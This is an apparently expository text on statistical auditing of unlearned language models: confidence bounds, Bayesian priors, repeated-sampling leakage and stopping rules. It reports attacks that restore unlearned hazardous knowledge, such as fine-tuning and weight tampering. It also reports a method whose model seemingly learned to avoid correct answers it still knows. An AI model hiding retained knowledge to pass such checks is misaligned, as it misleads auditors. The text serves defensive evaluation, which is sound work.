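With at least 95% confidence, every question with no leaked answers has a leak rate of at most 6.8%, even if other questions leaked. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, give the matching rule of three, ln(M/α)/n for M questions with n answers each, which is 7.0% here. They prove that no method valid for all possible rates can give a much tighter bound in general. They also warn against replacing M with the number of questions that had no leaked answers, because the auditor learns that number from the same answers and using it makes the bound too low.

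Correcting for 400 questions instead of one multiplies the bound by only about three, because the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of questions.

When none of the 400 questions leaks during testing, the auditor can get a tighter bound than 6.8%. The pooled bound limits the average leak rate to 0.00585%, so the 400 rates add up to at most 2.34%. Even if one question accounted for the whole sum, it would leak no more than about 2.3% of the time. This bound covers the worst of the 400 questions and is the same as the bound for a single question picked in advance.

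An auditor can plan to report a bound of 2.3% if every answer is clean, and a bound of 6.8% for the clean questions if any answer leaks. The combined rule is still wrong in at most 5% of audits. If no question leaks more than 6.8% of the time, only the 2.3% claim can be wrong, and it is wrong less than 5% of the time. If some question does leak more often than that, the reported bound can be wrong only when such a question comes out clean, and the Bonferroni correction limits the chance of that to 5%.

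### The first use on unlearned models

In 2024 Scholten and colleagues became the first to apply the Clopper–Pearson bound to unlearned models. For each question, they draw n answers, count the number S that leak, and compute

M_bin = B(1 − α; S + 1, n − S).

This is the one-sided bound from above, with S in place of x. They normally drew 1,024 answers and used 99% confidence, so a question with no leaks would get a bound of 0.45%.

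In one test, Scholten and colleagues used a version of the language model Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They asked it questions about the books and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the right keyword. With greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most likely next word, the unlearning looked successful. When they sampled answers instead, the upper bound was above 10% for 38% of the questions.

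With 1,024 samples, the upper bound exceeds 10% only when about 80 or more answers leak, so a bound that high is not the result of too few samples. For more than a third of the questions, then, the model gave the forgotten keyword in at least roughly one of every 13 answers, even though its greedy answers did not contain it.

Each bound in this test applies to a single question, with no correction for the number of questions. At 99% confidence, at most one in a hundred bounds is expected to be too low. The lack of correction would matter if a developer wanted to use the lowest bounds as proof that particular facts were gone, but it doesn't matter for showing that the model leaks.

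Their other unlearning test used TOFU, a benchmark built from the profiles of 200 fictitious authors, and the small model Phi-1.5. They sampled 1,024 answers to an individual question and scored each by its word overlap with the correct answer. Some unlearning methods had identical scores under greedy decoding but very different spreads of scores when sampled, so one method might give an answer close to the truth only rarely while another with the same greedy score did so fairly often.

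Because overlap is a matter of degree, Scholten and colleagues used a second metric for this test. It bounds the probability that an answer scores above a threshold x. They take the share of sampled answers above x and add

√(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

With 1,024 answers at 99% confidence, the second metric adds 4.7 percentage points to the observed share of answers that score above x. Even if no answer scores above x, the bound is 4.7%, about ten times the 0.45% from the Clopper–Pearson formula. But the second metric holds for all thresholds at once, so the auditor can choose x after seeing the scores. An auditor who fixes one threshold beforehand and finds no answer above it should use the Clopper–Pearson bound.

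In all these tests, Scholten and colleagues used top-p sampling with p set to 0.9, so at each step the model chose only among the most likely words that together made up 90% of the probability. A leak that starts with a less likely word can never appear under this setting, but it could if a user turned the cutoff off. Nazeri and colleagues saw a similar effect with temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. When they sampled answers to one prompt, they got no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

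Scholten and colleagues also propose an unlearning method that makes the model's answers to forget-set questions less varied, and it reduced leakage in their sampling tests. But a model with less varied answers can get a very low bound by repeating one wrong answer, even if the correct answer is still in its weights.

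## Using a Beta posterior and choosing its prior

The exact bound doesn't give a probability for one particular model. To get one, the auditor has to state how likely each value of p seemed before the first attempt. This is the *prior*, a probability distribution over p. Using Bayes' theorem, the auditor multiplies the prior at each value of p by the probability of the record at that value, then rescales the result so that its total is 1. This gives the *posterior*, the auditor's belief about p after the attempts.

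A prior from the Beta family keeps the calculation simple. The density of a Beta(a, b) distribution is proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1),

where a and b are positive numbers that set its shape. The probability of n failures is (1 − p)^n, and multiplying the two gives

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b + n − 1).

This is the density of a Beta(a, b + n) distribution, so the auditor only has to add n to b, and would add any successes to a. The two parameters therefore act like counts of successes and failures seen beforehand, and the posterior mean is a/(a + b + n). The 95% upper limit is the 0.95 quantile of the posterior, written B(0.95; a, b + n), and p lies below it with 95% posterior probability.

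### Default priors disagree after a clean record

Statisticians have several default priors for people who don't want to choose their own. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all values of p as equally likely. After 300 failures, its upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/301), or 0.990%, almost the same as the exact confidence bound of 0.994%. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), has more weight near 0 and 1, and its limit is 0.64%. Priors with even more weight near 0 and 1 give lower limits: 0.19% for Beta(0.1, 0.1) and 0.001% for Beta(0.01, 0.01).

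The limits differ this much because 300 failures are almost equally likely at any very low rate. Their probability is 97% if p is 0.01% and 99.7% if p is 0.001%. If the prior made the lower rate ten times as likely as the higher one, the posterior does too, to a close approximation. A few successes would rule out the lowest rates and so remove most of the disagreement. With 10 successes in 300 attempts, the uniform prior gives a limit of 5.6% and the Jeffreys prior 5.4%.

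The uniform prior can also go badly wrong when an auditor applies it separately to many questions. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) keeps a separate Beta posterior for each prompt in a benchmark. Suppose an auditor did this with uniform priors for the audit of 400 questions with 128 clean answers each. Every question would have a posterior mean of 1/130, or 0.77%, and the average over the 400 would be 0.77% with hardly any uncertainty. The exact bound on that average is only 0.006%. The posterior is far too high because 400 independent uniform priors together imply, before any testing, that the average leak rate is almost certainly about 50%. A better prior would link the questions, so that clean answers to some of them lower the expected rate for the rest.

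### The contrast agent

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that no default prior is neutral when no events have been observed. Their main example comes from Hanley and Lippman-Hand's paper on the rule of three. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first report on a new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom had such a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, twelve times the known risk of the old one.

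Winkler and colleagues first tried the priors Beta(a, a) with a between 0 and 1, which include the usual defaults. The 95% limit was 1.8% at a = 1 and approached zero as a did. With only 10 patients, the limit at a = 1 would be 23.8%. They also point out that all these priors are symmetric, so each gives a 50% probability that the new agent harms more than half of the patients who receive it, which no radiologist would believe.

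For an informed prior, they used the old agent's risk of 0.15% as the mean and assumed a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%, five times the old agent's risk. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) distribution fits both assumptions. After 167 patients without a reaction, it becomes Beta(0.042, 194.96), which has a mean of 0.022% and an upper limit of 0.11%. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%.

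Much of that drop comes from the prior, which already had a limit of 0.75% before the first patient. The prior also implies something nobody stated. Because a is as low as 0.042, half of the prior's weight lies below a risk of about one in 700 million. Two reasonable judgments and a convenient formula have produced near certainty that the new agent is harmless or nearly so. This doesn't undermine the general argument for informed priors, but anyone who fits a Beta distribution to two numbers should check what else it implies.

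Jovanovic and Levy proposed a simpler Bayesian version of the rule in 1997. As Winkler and colleagues describe it, a uniform prior gives an upper limit of about 3/(n + 1), and a Beta(1, b) prior with b of at least 1 gives 3/(n + b), so prior knowledge counts as extra failures. Winkler and colleagues object that fixing the first parameter at 1 is arbitrary, and doing so changes the result here. A Beta(1, b) prior whose mean is the old agent's risk has b of about 666, so the limit is 3/833, or 0.36%, which is over three times the limit from Winkler and colleagues' own prior.

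### When a cautious limit misleads

Using an upper limit can make a later calculation less cautious. Winkler and colleagues came to the problem through Casey, Smith's newborn daughter. She was the first baby to test positive for a rare genetic disorder in a screening program that had already tested about 13,000 newborns. The chance that she had the disorder depended on the test's false positive rate, and none of the earlier tests had given a false positive.

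Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, take the disorder to affect one baby in 250,000. If the false positive rate were zero, Casey would certainly have it. With the rule of three's limit of 3/13,000, her chance would be only 1.7%. A high false positive rate is a cautious assumption about the test, but it makes the disease look unlikely, which is not cautious for the patient. They used a Beta(1, 999) prior instead, whose posterior mean is 1/14,000, and got 5.3%. (Casey turned out to be healthy.)

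An auditor could make the same mistake with a grader. Suppose the grader raised no false alarms on 1,000 answers from a model that never had the knowledge, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on its false alarm rate. Suppose also that one in 1,000 answers from the unlearned model really leaks and the grader flags every leak. If the auditor uses the 0.3% limit as the false alarm rate, a flagged answer has a 25% chance of being a real leak. With the posterior mean under a uniform prior, 1/1,002, the chance is 50%, so using the seemingly cautious limit would make a real leak easier to dismiss.

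For calculations like these, Winkler and colleagues recommend using the whole posterior, or its mean when the question is about the next case. Quigley and colleagues note that combining several upper limits makes the result even more pessimistic. They suggest 2/(5n) as a best estimate after n trials without an event, which is 0.13% for 300 trials.

### A prior for an unlearned model

Unlearning often only suppresses knowledge, as the review *SoK* (2025) also concludes, so an auditor has good reason to expect leaks. Shankar and colleagues describe attacks by Łucki and others in which fine-tuning on as few as 10 unrelated examples restored most of one model's hazardous capabilities.

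How strong the prior should be depends on the kind of attempt. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried 11 attacks on 65 unlearned models, 64 that they had made using eight methods and one released by another team. The original model got 70% of the hazardous biology questions right. For the best model from each method, the strongest prompt attack brought accuracy to between 27% and 39%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Attacks that altered the model's weights or activations brought it to between 57% and 71% for seven of the eight methods. The eighth stayed at 36%, but that model could barely write fluently. An auditor who tests only prompts shouldn't base the prior on fine-tuning results.

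Rybak and colleagues tested seven unlearning methods on the same 400 questions, and their results can supply numbers for the prior. Depending on the method, between 0% and 4.75% of the questions produced leaks when asked plainly, and between 8.25% and 60% did under their prompt-optimizing search. A Beta distribution with the same mean and spread as the seven plain-question rates is roughly Beta(0.54, 41.8), and the one for the search is roughly Beta(1.7, 4.4).

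After 300 failed searches, each on a randomly chosen question, the search prior gives an upper limit of 1.4%, well above the 0.99% from a uniform prior. But after 300 plain questions without a leak, the plain-question prior gives 0.59%, which is lower than even the Jeffreys limit. Most unlearned models leak, but most of them don't leak often when someone just asks. Both priors are rough, since they come from seven methods applied to one small model, and the search program could see the hidden answers. The literature may also overstate leakage, because researchers have more reason to publish an attack that works than one that fails.

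The model's developer may offer a much more favorable prior. Smith and colleagues formed theirs partly by consulting the researchers who had developed the test, which made sense because those researchers knew it best. The developer of an unlearned model also knows it best, but wants the audit to go well. If it proposes Beta(1, 999), which has a mean of 0.1%, the upper limit after 300 failures is 0.23%, about a sixth of the limit from the search prior. The limit was already 0.30% before the audit, so the auditor's work has hardly changed it.

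A uniform prior becomes Beta(1, 999) after 998 failures, so a developer who proposes a Beta(1, 999) prior is in effect asking for credit for 998 failed attempts. The auditor can ask for records of those attempts and check that they used the same unit and the same kinds of attack as the audit. Without such records, the auditor shouldn't give credit for all 998.

More testing brings the two priors' results closer together. After 3,000 failures, the search prior gives 0.14% and the developer's prior gives 0.075%. The ratio between the results never falls below about 1.4, however many failures there are, because the priors have different values of a and failures only add to b.

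Some auditors will not want to defend an exact shape for the prior. Safety engineers can instead state only a few probabilities and use the least favorable prior that agrees with them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends this method. In one of its examples, an assessor with a uniform prior needs 4,602 clean runs to be about 99% sure that the next 46 will also be clean. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of p, the requirement rises to 46,861 runs.

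A simpler version works for a single claim about p. Suppose an auditor will commit only to a 10% chance that p is at most 0.1%. The least favorable prior puts that 10% at exactly 0.1% and the other 90% just above 1%. After 300 failures, the probability that p is at most 1% is then

(0.1 × 0.999^300) / (0.1 × 0.999^300 + 0.9 × 0.99^300) = 63%.

If the auditor starts from 50% instead of 10%, the result is 94%. In both cases, the exact bound for the same record is just under 1% at 95% confidence.

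### Predicting the next attempts

A posterior also gives the probability of future results, which statisticians call the posterior predictive distribution. The chance that the next attempt fails is (b + n)/(a + b + n). If it does fail, b goes up by one for the attempt after that, and so on. With a uniform prior and 300 failures so far, the chance that the next 300 all fail is

301/302 × 302/303 × … × 600/601 = 301/601.

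Nearly everything cancels, leaving 50.1%. There is therefore a 49.9% chance of at least one success in the next 300 attempts, even though the first 300 all failed. (At the 0.99% bound itself, the chance would be 95%.)

The first factor, 301/302, comes from Laplace's 1774 rule of succession, under which the next attempt after n failures in a row fails with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). The probability of 300 more failures in a row is 50%, not the 37% obtained by raising 301/302 to the power of 300, because each new failure is further evidence that p is low and so makes the next failure more likely.

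The prior matters as much here as for the upper limit. In the table, an attempt means a whole search in the first row and a single plain question in the fourth.

| Prior | 95% upper limit after 300 failures | Chance of a success in the next 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Search results, Beta(1.7, 4.4) | 1.4% | 69% |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.99% | 50% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.64% | 29% |
| Plain-question results, Beta(0.54, 41.8) | 0.59% | 29% |
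| Developer's proposal, Beta(1, 999) | 0.23% | 19% |

The rule of three limits the average number of successes in the next n attempts to three, and the actual number can be higher. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) shows that it is a mistake to read the rule as a limit on the actual number, as people sometimes do. Under a uniform prior, the chance of no success in the next n attempts is about 1/2, the chance of exactly one is about 1/4, and the chance keeps halving with each additional success. The probability of three or fewer successes is therefore 93.75%, slightly short of 95%. Tuyl and colleagues suggest a "Rule of Four" for limiting the actual number.

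Many people found Laplace's rule too pessimistic. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) quotes an 1847 example from Augustus De Morgan. If 100 cases have all gone one way and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest going the same way. De Morgan accepted the result but thought that people usually know more than the count alone, for example that nature tends to follow general laws.

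A Beta posterior is continuous, so it gives zero probability to p = 0, however many attempts fail. An auditor who wants to claim that the attempts can never succeed needs a prior that puts some probability on exactly zero. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, trace this idea to Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys, and credit the biologist J. B. S. Haldane with the mixed prior that puts it into practice. Haldane's default version puts half the probability on p = 0 and spreads the other half uniformly from 0 to 1. Observing n failures and no successes then multiplies the odds that p = 0 by n + 1, so 300 failures raise its probability from 50% to 99.7%. This result depends on the uniform half, under which a leaky model would be very unlikely to produce 300 failures in a row. If the plain-question prior replaced the uniform half,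 a leaky model would still have a 32% chance of doing so, and the probability that p = 0 would rise only to 76%.

### Choosing between a bound and a posterior

A posterior suits an audit when someone has to decide what to do with this particular model. Kaur's rule is to release the model only if the odds that it is unsafe, given the evidence, are below the harm of a needless delay divided by the harm of an unsafe release. Suppose a safe model leaks on 0.5% of attempts and an unsafe one on 1%. Seeing no leaks in 300 attempts is 4.5 times as likely with the safe model, so starting odds of 9 to 1 that the model is unsafe fall to 2 to 1, and even odds fall to 1 to 4.5. A regulator who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as harmful as a needless delay would need odds below 1 to 100, so 300 failed attempts aren't enough in either case. The 0.99% bound isn't enough to make this decision because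 it includes neither the starting odds nor the harms.

A confidence bound is better for a published result that people with different interests will read. The developer's prior cut the limit to less than a quarter of the one from the uniform prior without any extra attempts, and outsiders may have no way to tell whether that prior was justified. The exact bound doesn't require a prior, and its 95% guarantee holds across audits whatever the true rate is.

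In separate letters about the article by Winkler and colleagues, Browne (2002) noted that an investigator who is unwilling to state a prior will still want a confidence limit, and Eddings (2002) doubted that any probability distribution can represent ignorance. Eddings proposed publishing the likelihood, (1 − p)^n, so that readers can draw their own conclusions. Winkler and colleagues liked the idea but replied that many readers couldn't do the rest of the calculation. They want researchers to commit to a prior, report the posterior and show how other reasonable priors would change it.

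An auditor can satisfy both sides with little extra work. When all n independent attempts fail, n determines the whole likelihood, so a report that gives n, the unit and the exact bound lets readers apply their own priors. The auditor can then add posteriors under two or three named priors, including one based on published attacks of the same kind.

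## How many failed attempts a claim needs

A bound on the per-attempt success rate covers one attempt, but an attacker can usually try again. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

After n failures, the highest rate still standing is U, for which (1 − U)^n = α. Raising both sides to the power k/n gives (1 − U)^k = α^(k/n), so the attacker's chance is at most

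1 − α^(k/n).

After 300 failures, the upper limit on an attacker's chance of success is 4.9% for 5 tries, 26% for 30 and 95% for 300. All three limits hold together at 95% confidence, because they follow from the single claim that p, the chance that one try succeeds, is at most 0.99%. However many failures an audit records, the limit for the same number of further tries is 95%.

### Planning for an attacker who tries k times

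An auditor can also start from the attacker and work backwards. To keep the attacker's chance at or below some limit β, the auditor solves 1 − α^(k/n) ≤ β for n:

n ≥ k × ln(α)/ln(1 − β).

With α and β both at 5%, the ratio of the logarithms is 2.996/0.0513, or 58.4. The auditor therefore needs about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker. At the highest rate that this plan accepts, the auditor's attempts would produce three successes on average, and the attacker's only a twentieth of one. (Averaging over the posterior from a uniform prior would lower the factor to about 19.)

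| Attacker's tries (k) | Rate that gives the attacker a 5% chance | Failures needed for a 5% limit | Failures needed for a 50% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 195 | 585 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 19,500 | 58,404 | 4,322 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1.95 million | 5.84 million | 432,193 |

The right k is the total number of attempts by everyone who might try to recover the knowledge. If a single recovery does the damage, a thousand people who each make 100 attempts are equivalent to one attacker who makes 100,000. A company that runs the model on its own servers can cap the number of queries per account, but nothing limits k once someone has published the weights.

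The formula also assumes that the attacker can tell when an attempt has succeeded. Someone looking for a forgotten password can, by testing each candidate. But the limit overstates the danger from someone looking for a stranger's date of birth, who may end up with 50 different dates and no way to choose between them.

### What a clean test can hide

Kaur instead calculates how often a model with a given leak rate would pass. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that responds harmfully to 0.1% of such prompts has a 59% chance of getting through all 520 without a harmful answer. To bring that chance below 5%, an evaluator needs 2,995 prompts, compared with 299 if the true rate is 1%. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, and a model with the 0.1% rate would still have a 12% chance of passing it.

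As the behavior gets rarer, adding prompts eventually stops being worthwhile. Suppose an evaluator wants to distinguish a model that leaks once in 100,000 attempts from one that leaks half as often. Seeing no leaks in 100,000 attempts lowers the odds that the model is the leakier one by only 39%. Kaur concludes that evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks in this range and rely on other kinds of evidence.

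A strict test can also reject good models. To exclude leak rates above 0.1%, an auditor requires 2,995 failed attempts in a row. A model with a rate of 0.01%, ten times better than required, will still leak at least once in 26% of such audits. To pass 95% of the time, a model needs a rate below about 0.0017%, which is again a factor of 58 below the 0.1% limit.

One remedy is to decide before testing to allow one success. With about 4,740 attempts and at most one success, the 95% bound is still 0.1%, and the model with a rate of 0.01% now passes 92% of the time instead of 74%. This is reasonable for a claim about a rate, but it makes less sense if the developer has promised that the knowledge is gone, since one genuine recovery disproves that.

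### The same limit in software testing

Software engineers reached similar conclusions about aircraft. A common requirement for critical equipment in civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that this isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

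It is hard to show that a program meets the requirement. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for some period without failing has an even chance of running that long again. To claim a median of a billion hours before the next failure, testers would therefore have to observe a billion hours without one. If they want to claim a million hours after testing for only a thousand, they must already have believed that the figure was roughly a million before they started.

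In the same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

Auditors of language models can more easily run many attempts, because they can sample thousands of answers in parallel and each takes seconds. Fine-tuning runs take far more compute. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back on their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that faster computers had made very long tests feasible. When many tests are feasible, doubts about the test equipment, and about the program that decides whether each result is correct, matter more. They also denied ever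 setting a fixed numerical ceiling on what testing can show.

If the grader in an unlearning audit recognizes only 70% of successful recoveries, the number of attempts needed for k = 1,000 rises from 58,404 to about 83,400. Lucky guesses are a more basic obstacle. Suppose a model that never had the knowledge would still guess the answer once in 10,000 tries. In 58,404 attempts it would be right about six times on average, and its chance of never guessing correctly would be 0.3%. Even a perfectly unlearned model would almost certainly fail the test, so the auditor has to choose facts that are harder to guess or compare the model with one that never learned them.

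### How leakage grows with repeated answers

Reisizadeh and colleagues use a measure called leak@k to quantify how much real unlearned models leak over repeated tries. For one question, leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing of k independent answers. If each answer either leaks or doesn't, this is the probability that at least one of the k leaks. They then average over the questions.

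The simplest way to estimate leak@k is to draw k answers and keep the highest score, but the result varies a lot from one draw to the next. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead draw n = 200 answers per question and average the highest score over every possible group of k. If c of the n answers leak, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

The fraction is the share of groups of k answers that contain no leak. With 2 leaks in 200 answers, the estimated chance that a group contains at least one leak is 9.8% for k = 10 and 87% for k = 128.

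With no leaks in 200 answers, the estimate is zero for every k, but it is not an upper bound and does not rule out later leaks. The exact 95% upper bound after 200 failures is a 1.49% chance of a leak per answer, which still allows up to an 85% chance of at least one leak in the next 128 answers.

On TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, the researchers counted an answer as a leak if a separate language model judged that it implied the correct answer. The table shows results for a small Llama model with unrestricted sampling. NPO, BLUR-NPO, LoUK and RULE are unlearning methods, and the researchers developed RULE.

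| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 60.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Retrained without the forget set | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |

A low leak rate with one answer doesn't guarantee a low leak rate with many. LoUK leaked less than half as often as BLUR-NPO with one answer but slightly more often with 128.

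The retrained model in the last row never saw these authors, yet 62% of the questions produced a "leak" within 128 answers, presumably through guesses and a lenient judge. Much of the 55% for BLUR-NPO may therefore not be leakage. RULE's 4.1% is oddly low, because a model that had forgotten these authors should guess correctly about as often as the retrained one. RULE repeatedly samples answers from the model and trains against those that leak, so the low figure suggests that the model has learned to avoid correct answers, which it may still know.

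On MUSE-News, a benchmark built from BBC articles, the score was word overlap with a short reference answer. NPO's score rose from 0.23 with one answer to 0.94 with 128 answers, close to the model's 0.97 before unlearning. RULE helped less here, and its score rose from 0.15 to 0.68.

On the biology questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, a model unlearned with a method called RMU leaked more as k grew, but only with loose sampling settings. The model unlearned with NPO stayed at 26% accuracy whatever the settings. That score didn't reflect successful forgetting, because when the researchers added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and its free-form answers were gibberish.

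Across the benchmarks, the cutoff for unlikely words affected leakage more than the temperature did. On TOFU, even at a high temperature, leakage hardly grew with k when the model could choose only from the words that made up the top 20% of the probability.

#### The power law and its limits

Reisizadeh and colleagues summarize each curve with a power law. If L_k is the leakage over k answers, the part that has not leaked shrinks as

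1 − L_k = (1 − L_1) × k^(−γ),

where a larger γ means faster growth. They report γ = 0.359 for the TOFU model before unlearning, 0.223 for NPO and 0.006 for RULE.

If every question had the same leak rate p, the fraction of questions that had not leaked after k tries would be (1 − p)^k, which falls much faster than a power of k once k is large. The actual decline is slower because leak rates differ between questions. Those with the highest rates leak in the first few tries, and those that remain have lower rates. This also explains why RULE's leakage reached only 4.1%. A uniform rate of 0.1% would have produced about 12% over 128 answers, so a few questions must account for most of the leaks.

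The law fits leaky models well but is unreliable for extrapolating from models that leak little. For RULE, it gives 1.3% at 8 answers and 3.0% at 128, but the measured figures were 0.6% and 4.1%. The measured curve is steeper at the end than the fitted one. The law predicts only 4.6% at 2,048 answers, although the measured figure rose by 1.2 percentage points between 64 and 128 answers alone.

#### What zero leaks over 128 answers would exclude

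Suppose a better method produced no leaks in 128 answers to each of TOFU's 400 forget-set questions. The limit this places on the chance of a leak depends on what the attacker does. If an attacker picks one question at random and asks it 128 times, the 95% upper confidence limit is 0.75%, even if the questions leak at different rates. If an attacker asks all 400 questions 128 times each, the limit is 95%, because this repeats the whole audit, which counts as only one failed attempt.

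An attacker who wants one particular fact is in between. If the auditor looks only at the 128 answers to the question about that fact, the upper limit on the chance that another 128 tries recover it is again 95%. The other 51,072 answers barely help the person whom the fact is about.

### When to stop

An auditor who fixes n in advance and makes exactly n attempts can use the clean-record bound unchanged. The bound also holds if the auditor stops early or continues for longer, provided they report it only if no attempt has succeeded. If the true success rate is 1%, the bound drops below it only if the first 299 attempts all fail. That happens in just under 5% of audits, and making more attempts can't raise that share.

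The protection disappears once the auditor can continue after a success. An auditor who keeps sampling until the general Clopper–Pearson bound looks good has many chances to stop at a lucky moment. A more tempting way to continue is to patch the model and start again. The developer trains away the leak that the auditor found, the auditor makes 299 fresh attempts, and they repeat this until a version passes.

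Suppose the patches never work and every version has a rate just above the limit. Each round still has a 5% chance of passing by luck. Over five rounds, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^5 = 22.6%.

The final report would show a clean record at 95% confidence, but the false assurance rate could be as high as 23%. After 14 rounds, that rate would be above 50%.

In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) considered how long to test software after it has failed an earlier test and the fault has been fixed. The problem arose in the assessment of a nuclear reactor's protection software. The electricity company had offered to show that the software would fail in at most one of every 1,000 emergencies. Showing this with 99% confidence takes 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure. If the software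 failed in one of them, the engineers would have to fix the fault and test the software again.

Littlewood and Wright showed that repeating the original test after a failure can be too lenient. Repeating it seemed cautious because it gave no credit for the successful runs before the failure, but it also ignores the failure itself. They used a uniform prior, assumed that the fix left the failure rate unchanged, and counted every run so far. If the software had failed on its 1,000th run, the next test would need 5,635 clean runs, compared with 4,602 for the original test under the same prior. If it had failed on the last run of the original test, 2,033 more would be enough.

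They preferred to state the requirement as a probability of getting through a given number of future emergencies. Under that rule, the test after a failure is always longer than the one before, however late the failure came. This fits an unlearning audit well, since the risk there also comes from future attempts.

Neither version allows for a fix that makes things worse, and Littlewood and Wright admit they had no good model for one. An unlearning patch changes weights throughout the network, so fixing one leak could cause another. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later methods that use evidence from the original system to assess the changed one. One of them assumes the change was an improvement, and an auditor of a patched model would first have to justify that assumption.

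#### Splitting the error level across rounds

An auditor who doesn't want to assume anything about the patches can count only the attempts on the latest version and divide α among the rounds. With five rounds and an α of 1% in each, the total chance of false assurance is at most 5%, and excluding success rates above 1% takes 459 failures per round instead of 299.

If nobody knows how many rounds there will be, the auditor can halve the share each time, using 2.5% for the first round, 1.25% for the second, and so on. The shares never add up to more than 5%. The first round needs 368 failed attempts, the second 437 and the third 505, so each round needs about 69 more than the last.

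The auditor must fix the shares of the error level before the first round. In an example from Mandap and colleagues, someone runs two independent tests, waits for the results, and then assigns the whole 5% error level to the more favorable one. The shares still add up to 5%, but the true error rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

Each round also needs fresh prompts. A developer who has trained against the prompts that recovered the knowledge can usually make those prompts fail, so a retest with them would mostly measure that training. RULE's low figures on TOFU need the same caution, because the method trains the model on the forget-set questions that the researchers then used to test it.

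Patching also brings diminishing returns. Testing finds frequent faults first, so the remaining ones are rare and slow to find. In data from one command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that after 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the current average time between failures, and after 130 it was 70 times. An auditor should expect a similar pattern if a developer removes leaks one at a time.

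### When plain sampling is out of reach

Few auditors will make 5.84 million attempts, but some questions about rare leaks don't require sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). An auditor who knows the forgotten text and can see these probabilities can multiply together those of the text's tokens to get the exact chance that the model will produce the text from a given prompt. This takes a single pass through the model.

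*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. A Llama model that always took the most likely token produced a slightly different passage, which would count as a failed extraction. But an exact calculation showed that the model had a 14.3% probability of producing the true passage, or about one answer in seven.

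The calculation covers only one exact wording. Including two other continuations, each nearly the same as the original, raised the total for that passage to at least 35.8%. Adding up every near copy is impossible, because a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with at most two tokens changed. Sampling is also slow. Cooper and colleagues estimate that reliably measuring a rate of 0.1% takes about 100,000 samples per passage.

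One solution is a version of beam search, which extends the 20 or so most likely partial texts at each step and drops the rest. The probabilities of the near copies it finds add up to a guaranteed lower bound on the leak rate. For one *Gatsby* passage, the bound was about 1%, which was 89% of the estimate from 10,000 samples, and finding it took about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. This result is for memorization in ordinary models. An unlearned model may have lost the original wording but kept the fact, so an auditor should also try paraphrases.

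Importance sampling is more flexible. The auditor draws answers from a model that leaks often, such as the one before unlearning, and weights each leak by its probability under the unlearned model divided by its probability under the sampled model. If a leaked answer has a probability of 50% under the original model and one in a million under the unlearned one, each occurrence counts as two millionths of a leak. With a few hundred samples, the auditor can then measure a leak rate that plain sampling would almost never detect.

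The estimate is unreliable for leaks that the original model rarely produces. If the unlearned model reveals the fact only in fragments or in another language, samples from the original may never include such an answer, and the estimate will then be far too low. Nazeri and colleagues describe work by Angell and others that samples from unsafe versions of a model in this way, but object that it gives estimates without any guarantee.

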